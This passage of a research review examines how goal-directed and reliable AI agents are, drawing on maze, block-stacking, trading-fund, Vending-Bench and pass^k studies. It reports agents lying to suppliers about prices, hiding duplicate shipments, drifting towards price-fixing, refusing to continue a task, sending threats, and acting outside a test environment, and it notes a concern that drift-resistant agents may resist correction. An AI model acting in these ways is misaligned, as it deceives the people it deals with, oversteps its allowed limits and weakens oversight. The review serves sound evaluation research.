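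Everitt and colleagues' test of persistence depends less on such messages, because the setback comes while the agent is acting. The agent has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses when it reaches a preset height, and the agent can then stop or start again. One version of GPT-4 gave up after a five-block tower fell, reasoning that the wind might make building infeasible. After its 11-block tower fell, Gemini 1.5 Pro started again and stacked all 15 blocks.

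Persistence matched the goal-directedness scores only loosely, because the Gemini models, three of the eight in the main experiment, did not fit the pattern. Giving up is also an ambiguous sign. An agent could stop because the program's messages described construction as "very difficult" in strong winds and explicitly offered the option of stopping, although another attempt carried no penalty.

Some of the procedures may have raised the scores. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which the model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened mostly with smaller models. If an agent ran out of steps because it had lost track of the goal, excluding the run makes it look more goal-directed. In the three tasks with two towers, the prompt also told the models that they effectively had to assess every possible arrangement, because without a hint none of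 them reliably understood that their first idea might not be the best. An agent that needs this hint may do worse on a task without one.

The experiment also left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but the models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Current agents rely on reasoning models and have had much more training in tool use. No one appears to have repeated the blocks experiment with models from 2026, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models.

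### An agent's route through a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, in more depth. The agent could see the whole grid and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to mazes with no circular paths. The agent attempted each grid ten times, and a run ended if it exceeded 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. A search algorithm found the shortest routes, and a move counted as correct if it lay on one of them.

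The agent's moves were correct 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The agent did equally well on reflected and rotated grids, which rules out a simple habit such as always moving right. An agent with that habit would have done worse when the goal was on the left.

The agent could also handle an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. As noted earlier, it sometimes went off course when the grid contained a useless key. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed through a useless key. The agent picked up the key in about two thirds of the runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key.

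These results do not show why the agent made more mistakes in harder mazes, because the study has no separate estimate of what the agent could have done. Arghal and colleagues also ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting, because on large, dense grids it would not finish reasoning even with 10,000 tokens. A low score could mean that the maze was too hard for the model, that the model reasoned too little, or that it misread the maze and chose sensibly based on that misreading.

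To investigate the last possibility, they trained probes on the network's activity just before it began to reason. Each probe used this activity and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. The best probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 by 11 grids. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. A simpler linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on the 11 by 11 grids, which suggests that the network does not store the map in a form that is easy to read.

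The decoded map combines the probe's outputs. The table compares the agent's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map. The last column shows how many of the agent's mistakes would have been correct moves if the decoded map had been accurate.

| Wall density | Right on the real grid | Right on the decoded map | Mistakes that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
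| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues base their claim that many mistakes came from a faulty map on the last column, but the other columns weaken it. If the agent were following the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid. On average, 82.5% of moves were right on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. In those cases, the error was probably in the probe's reading, not in the agent's representation of the maze. Some mistakes would also match a faulty map by chance, since two of the four moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal.

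Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to their method, which reduced a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate also makes more moves count as right, so the better fit proves little. The probes show that the network holds approximate information about where the agent and the goal are, but not how many mistakes came from a wrong map.

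A second set of probes predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned, the best of these probes predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for a random guess. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because an agent in a corridor often repeats the same move. Even so, the network's activity contains some information about moves several steps ahead, as one would expect if the model were planning a route.

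To test whether the network uses this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activity with activity recorded when the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing it at a single layer had no effect in any of 456 attempts, but replacing it at all layers at once, at certain points in the text, changed the agent's move. The replaced activity therefore matters as a whole. But replacing so much of it is close to giving the model a different maze, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent used the particular map or plan that the probes had found.

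The agent in these tests could see the whole maze, so it did not have to explore. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding the parts of the grid it had not yet reached. GPT-OSS-20B then ran into walls, doubled back unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. It reasoned mainly about the next step and ignored what it had already tried. Arghal and colleagues suspected that the models lacked the ability to solve these grids, perhaps because they had not been trained on similar problems, and left the grids out of the main study. Many office tasks resemble the hidden maze. For example, an agent preparing an expense claim cannot see a receipt until it opens the right email.

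### Changing what success is worth

A devaluation test changes the value of the goal, which neither experiment did. The closest recent work, Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), gives models different reasons to do well. They tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first asked each model to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different groups of people or animals. From these choices they built a ranking that correctly predicted about 94% of the model's other choices.

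Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for an outcome high in the model's ranking with entries written for one low in it. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

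| Difference between the two prompts | Entry in question | How often the judges preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without a direct appeal to try hard | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The models' preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Quality did drop when the outcome was harmful, which suggests that the models did not simply ignore the promise, even if they had no reason to believe in the sponsor. The direct appeal improved the work, which suggests, like the blocks experiment, that the models had been doing less than they could. Some of this improvement may only be extra length, because the appeal made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer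 and the judges tended to prefer longer entries.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong correlation between models' self-reported motivation and their performance, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both findings could be correct, because a model may report more motivation for tasks it already does well. The correlation would then not mean that motivation improves its work.

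Zhou and Ackerman gave their models no tools and no environment to act in, and did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. They also changed the value of a reward attached to the task, while the task remained worth doing. A model could be indifferent to a sponsor's promise and still stop booking a meeting when the user cancels it. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test for agents with tools, but it changes the means instead of the goal. The agent has several tools that do the same job, and the set that works changes without warning partway through the run. An agent that keeps calling the broken tools may be acting out of habit. Switching tools shows that an agent can find another way to the goal, but not that it would stop if the goal lost its value.

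Agents can also pursue an instruction when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents for "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to carry on with a task whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. On average, the models showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases. A habit of skipping checks could explain both this result and the carelessness in the blocks experiment. An agent with that habit might start building after a single reading, or carry out an impossible or harmful request without questioning it.

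Ability also complicates these results. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, looked safer than the others because they completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of the undesirable tasks. According to the study, they tried to do what the instruction asked but often lacked the ability to finish.

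## Whether agents keep to a goal over long runs

An agent that keeps to its goal in a small maze may still gradually depart from it over a thousand steps, which researchers call goal drift. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, but the model's prompt also changes during the run. At the start, the instruction is most of what the model reads. Hours later, it may be a few lines followed by tens of thousands of tokens of tool results and the agent's own earlier actions. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so fifty purchases of one kind make another more likely, whatever the instruction was. If the scaffold summarises old messages to save space, the summary may also omit the goal or a condition attached to it. For example, the note "bought more oil shares, profits up" doesn't record that profit was only a temporary aim.

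### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of the agent's context, gives the goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each trading quarter, the agent sees new prices and buys or sells stocks. Every stock suits either that goal or a competing one, such as maximising profit, so the agent's trades show which goal it is following.

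| Setting | What happens | Quarters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent has its goal and no pressure | The whole run |
| Pressure | News and emails favour the competing goal | 30 |
| Goal switching | The agent pursues the competing goal for 2 to 64 quarters as a temporary step, then has to return to its own | The 10 after the switch |
| Both | As in goal switching, with pressure after the switch | The 10 after the switch |

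Stakeholders pressure the agent by complaining about the fund's direction, and articles praise the fund's competitors, but nobody orders the agent to change its goal. Once the agent strays, other articles praise the new strategy. Emails arguing that higher profits would help pension funds worked better than blunt demands, which suggests that the pressure worked partly because the models were trained to be helpful.

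Goal switching is close to a devaluation test. For example, the agent might have to maximise profit until the fund passes $5 billion and then cut emissions. It must look up the fund's size with a tool and notice for itself that the condition has been met. After that, profit has no value, and an agent that keeps pursuing it resembles the rat that keeps pressing the lever after its reward has been devalued.

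Arike and colleagues calculate two scores, each by comparison with a baseline run:

Drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

Drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

Here φ is the share of its available money the agent put into stocks that fit its assigned goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio in stocks that fit its temporary goal. Negative results count as 0. If an agent invests 80% of its money in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift through action is 0.2. The subtraction matters because an agent that leaves a fifth of its money idle even in the baseline may just be cautious. Each reported score is an average over 20 random variations of the simulation.

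Under pressure alone, drift depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt only told the agent to maximise profit, the four models' scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, with the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both above 0.9. When the goal was to minimise emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only" goal, and that it should completely ignore the other consideration, significantly reduced drift in every case. An instruction only to maximise profit does not specify how much weight a manager should give to the fund's own stakeholders, so part of the drift from the profit goal may reflect how the agents interpreted the instruction rather than a failure to keep to it.

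The switching experiments always used the stronger wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift through action was zero in all 240 runs, and Arike and colleagues conclude that it kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The one large exception was a drift through inaction of 0.72, after 64 quarters of seeking profit and with pressure added. It bought the right stocks, but on average at least 72% of its final portfolio was stocks it had been instructed to sell. When the researchers asked it at the end of each run what goal it was following, it gave the assigned one every time, so an agent can evidently state its goal correctly while acting on only part of it.

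The other three models drifted more. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying the right stocks but became worse at selling the wrong ones as the first phase grew longer. Without pressure, models that misstated their goal nearly always described a blend of the two goals.

### Copying the record

Arike and colleagues ran four further experiments to find the cause. To test whether distance from the instruction was enough to cause drift, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Almost every model then drifted much less. They next restored the normal first phase but emptied the agent's record when it ended, leaving the accumulated stocks in the portfolio. Drift no longer rose with the length of that phase, so a more complicated portfolio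 was not the cause either. The remaining possible cause is the record of the agent's own profit-seeking.

The third experiment replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. The more of these the prompt contained, the more the agents later drifted, and the most affected models were broadly those that had drifted most before. Most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The drift score is also hard to interpret here, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools and so gets the maximum score for ceasing to trade, even though it has adopted no other goal.

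In the last experiment, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued runs that the other had begun. GPT-4o mini drifted less in this setup and Sonnet drifted more. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but a later study found much larger effects of this kind in newer models.

### Newer models that inherit drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with five newer models, testing two of them both with and without extended reasoning. They recalculated the drift score every quarter, so an agent that strayed could recover. If the fund was fully invested, the score equalled the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, while all the newer models scored zero apart from small fluctuations.

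Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, before a newer model took over for ten more with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. When one model hands unfinished work to another, a model that never drifts in its own runs may therefore still continue the other model's drift.

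In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 quarters, then continued for ten more before the newer model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently reached zero drift. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also failed to sell such stocks a year earlier. Unclear wording in the prompt sometimes contributed. GPT-5 mini often fell short in the 30-quarter takeover until the prompt stated that its budget included the stocks it already held.

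Models can also drift because of their own earlier actions. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to say that its goal was to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. Claude with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

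The drift was weaker in a second environment, a simulated emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while under pressure from messages and patient deaths to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over a run that had already drifted in this environment, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They also note that a model may prefer one of the two goals, so a high drift score could reflect an objection to the instruction. Their tests cover models from 2025 and choices between two clearly opposed goals, so they provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026 or about work that involves finer trade-offs.

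### Running a vending machine

In the fund, an agent drifts towards a second goal that someone has introduced. Agents can also lose track of their goal when nothing competes with it. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each step of the job is easy.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee to keep the vending machine in place. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email and waits for deliveries. A subagent, standing in for a human worker, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from price, variety, season, weather and day of the week. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, the money in the machine and its unsold goods at their wholesale price. A run ends after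 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, which typically used about 25 million tokens each.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
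| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Runs of the same model varied widely, which the averages don't show. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human participant never noticed. Yet it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which isn't in the table, did well once and failed within days the other four times. The comparison with people is weak because it rests on one participant who worked for five hours.

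### How a run falls apart

Failed runs usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its subagent to restock the machine. The goods sometimes didn't arrive until later that day, so the subagent reported an error. The agents then decided that something had gone badly wrong and tried to fix a problem that didn't exist, where a person would have waited or checked again.

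In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to an executive team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it refused, writing "The business is dead". Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

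Agents recovered only rarely. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. It then started narrating its situation as a story, noticed the date on a delivery email, and realised that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock. It stocked the machine and made some sales.

The scaffold had repeatedly prompted these agents to continue their mission, much as Auto-GPT repeated the user's goal on every pass. A reminder of the goal can't help an agent that believes its shop has closed. These failures look more like the maze errors that Arghal and colleagues traced to a wrong map than like the fund manager's drift. The agent first forms a false belief about its situation, then gives up the goal because it believes the goal has become impossible.

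Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns came from a full context. Their scaffold showed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens, so they compared the day the context reached that limit with the day sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full after 51 days and its sales stopped after 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro's sales stopped after 25 days, long before its context would have been full at 111. Across nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger context. A full context therefore can't be the whole explanation for the breakdowns.

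The loss of old information could still have played a part. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped, on average, only after the scaffold had begun to discard early messages. The agents had databases for notes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never reread them.

### A simulated year

The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and scores agents only on the money in the bank at the end. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

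The table combines that page's standings with those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted 24 September. Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
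| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had stood out earlier in the year with just over $8,000. Progress has been uneven, since Claude Opus 5.5 earns less than Claude Opus 5. Results also still vary between runs of the same model. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 around Claude Opus 5's average, far more than that model's lead over Claude Opus 4.7.

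The best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the first version every model tested eventually stopped selling on average. They also find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers, so a higher balance may reflect better buying more than better coherence. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending simulation, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The leading models also have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate, not based on a human run, that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

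### Pursuing a goal past its limits

Some of the agents that stay coherent for a year use that coherence to cheat their suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid its previous supplier, cut them by about a fifth, and presented them to a new supplier as the real ones. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of concealing duplicate shipments into its notes, which are meant to keep the agent consistent, and this made its dishonesty consistent. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose, so ordinary memory lapses are excluded.

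In the version with competing machines, agents can also fix prices. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

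The deception is partly due to the prompt, which says that only the agent's bank balance counts. The suppliers are also simulated, and an agent that suspects this may see less harm in deceiving them. But high earnings didn't require deceit, since Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer.

Agents have also crossed boundaries outside the vending business. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their test environment during an evaluation, according to METR's August 2026 report and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

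Behaviour of this kind can be strongly goal-directed on the earlier definitions. The agent plans, works around obstacles and chooses its actions by their results. It fails because it pursues the aim of an instruction and ignores the limits that normally come with it. Suppose the office assistant finds no free slot in Helen Marsh's calendar and deletes her doctor's appointment to make one. The assistant books the meeting and shows more persistence than one that reports that Thursday is full, but a user who asks for a meeting doesn't mean for it to be booked that way.

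A measure based only on the goal can give the wrong agent a higher score. If the goal is profit and two agents are equally able to lie, Everitt and colleagues' measure gives a lower score to the agent that turns down a profitable lie than to the one that tells it. Researchers can avoid this by including limits on the agent's behaviour in the goal, but they have to identify those limits in advance.

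Tests of drift have the opposite bias, since an agent scores better if it ignores people who want it to change its goal. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that strongly resist drift may also resist correction. In one of their experiments, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit and the user then directly told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models consistently did what the user asked. Menon and colleagues score following the system prompt as correct, but it would be wrong if the user owned the fund and had changed her mind.

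## What reliability means and how much of it agents show

An agent that consistently pursues its goal can still book Helen Marsh's meeting correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, given the same request and calendar. Engineers call a system reliable if it performs its intended function for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability, because it leaves out how likely the system is to perform correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone relies on it. They also count some refusals as reliable behaviour, such as when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the matter to a person. Evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration tested, so changing the model, prompt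 or tools requires new tests.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. It suits tasks where a successful result can be identified and kept, such as writing code that comes with tests. It doesn't suit tasks like processing refunds, because a success on another attempt doesn't help a customer whose refund went wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure with τ-bench, called pass^k, which is the chance that all k runs succeed.

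To estimate pass^k for one task, researchers run the task n times, count the successes c, and calculate C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is the share of sets of k runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), the share of sets that contain at least one success. Averaging over the tasks gives the benchmark score.

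Suppose the office assistant books a meeting correctly in eight of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. That would be right if the assistant's true success rate were 80%, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The table shows what each method would give if the true rate were 80%.

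| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | C(c,8)/C(10,8) | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The estimator is far too high in some experiments and too low in others, but it averages to the true value. The shortcut averages 28.7% because taking the eighth power inflates lucky results more than it deflates unlucky ones. With so few runs, an estimate for a single task means very little, so only the average over many tasks is worth reporting.

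Applying the shortcut to a whole benchmark causes a different error, since it ignores how an agent's successes are spread across the tasks. Two agents can both average 50% and behave quite differently:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always right on half the tasks, always wrong on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The steady agent is better for handling refunds, as long as someone can find out which half of the tasks it can do. The erratic agent is better if a program can check each result and discard the failures.

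Early results from τ-bench fall between these extremes. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports repeated runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the 50 airline tasks. One agent used ReAct prompting, one used the model's built-in format for tool calls, and one reflected on its own work. A fourth used IRMA, the study's own method, which reformulates the agent's input.

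| GPT-4o agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.6% | 27.8% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Built-in tool calls | 42.4% | 31.2% | 26.6% | 23.2% | 20.0% |
| Self-reflection | 44.8% | 31.4% | 25.6% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| IRMA | 45.2% | 36.8% | 32.8% | 30.8% | 30.0% |

If all tasks had been equally hard for the agent with built-in tool calls, it would have solved 0.424⁵ of them, or 1.4%, in all five runs. It solved ten of the 50, or 20%. The self-reflecting agent and IRMA have single-run success rates less than half a percentage point apart, but IRMA solved 15 tasks in all five runs and the self-reflecting agent solved ten.

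On the 31 tasks with correct answer keys and clear instructions, the agent with built-in tool calls succeeded in 60.0% of single runs and solved 32.3% of the tasks in all five runs. The ten tasks it solved every time must therefore all have been among these 31. Even on these tasks, its success rate fell by nearly half when it had to succeed in all five runs.

### Why reliability falls as tasks get longer

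If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and any mistake ruins the task, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task. To finish 80% of the time, it would need a 99.78% chance of getting each step right. This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that one mistake does not make another more likely. Neither assumption holds for real agents, which can often undo a wrong click but may get every later step wrong if they misread the request.

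Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of this idea that does not require counting steps. In his model, an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means the work that a person would do in that time. Statisticians call the risk per unit of time a hazard rate. A constant hazard makes success fall off like radioactive decay:

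S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

By the same formula, the horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. The multiplier is 0.322 for 80%, 0.152 for 90% and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete tasks of a little over three hours 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Its 50% horizon would have to double about six times before it could complete ten-hour tasks 99% of the time.

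*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a difference of about three times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered close enough to his prediction given the noise in the data. The two horizons grew at similar speeds, so the gap was not closing. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

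The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to reconcile with the constant-hazard model. On the same original suite of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, nearly 11 times shorter. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. An agent with this 50% horizon should then complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, but Opus 4.5 completed about 80%. Both horizons are imprecise readings from a fitted curve, but they suggest that an agent that sometimes completes more than half a day's work may still fail one in five tasks that take a person half an hour.

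Ord has since dropped his assumption that the hazard rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that agents do worse than his earlier model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones. He took this to mean that an agent's risk of failure per minute falls as it works through a task.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the data, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of completing each hour of a hard one.

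| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Average as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 75% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 65.6% | 0.8% | 33.2% | 88% |

An agent's risk of failure per hour can stay constant within every task even though the averages make each extra hour look safer than the last. This happens when the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proves more generally in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the kind METR fits, however precisely measured, can show that the risk falls within tasks.

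Repeated runs can help to show whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is as hard as completing a two-hour task once, since both involve two hours of the same risk. An agent's pass^2, the chance that it succeeds in both of two runs, should therefore equal its single-run success rate on tasks twice as long. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the single task with the same success rate will be more than twice as long, because its later hours are safer, and if the risk rises, it will be less than twice as long. This comparison assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones as short tasks, and that runs of the same task are independent.

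If an agent's hazard is constant, its horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than its horizon for one success. Merlet Echavarría, whose 2026 preprint Zhao cites, found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average in METR's data. Zhao analysed the same data and found no model whose hazard clearly fell as a task went on. For the five most capable models in METR's original suite, the hazard appeared to rise. The evidence from METR's newer suite is mixed, and when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the rise was not clear for any of the ten leading models.

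A rising hazard could equally mean that mistakes build up over a run or that a four-hour task is more than four times as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Zhao's preprint needs independent checking because it has a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.

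Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either solved the task every time or failed it every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have been true of about 60% of the sets. On METR's tasks, then, agents behave a good deal more like the steady agent than the erratic one.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Counting how often an agent succeeds on repeated attempts tests it under only one set of conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looks at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear power stations, cars and industrial plants, identifies four concerns common to all of them, and turns these into twelve measures for agents.

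| Dimension | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way under the same conditions? | Compare results, actions and costs across five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Inject tool faults, change data formats or reword the instruction, then divide the new success rate by the normal one |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to have failed? | Ask it after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 |
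| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have GPT-4o read the transcripts |

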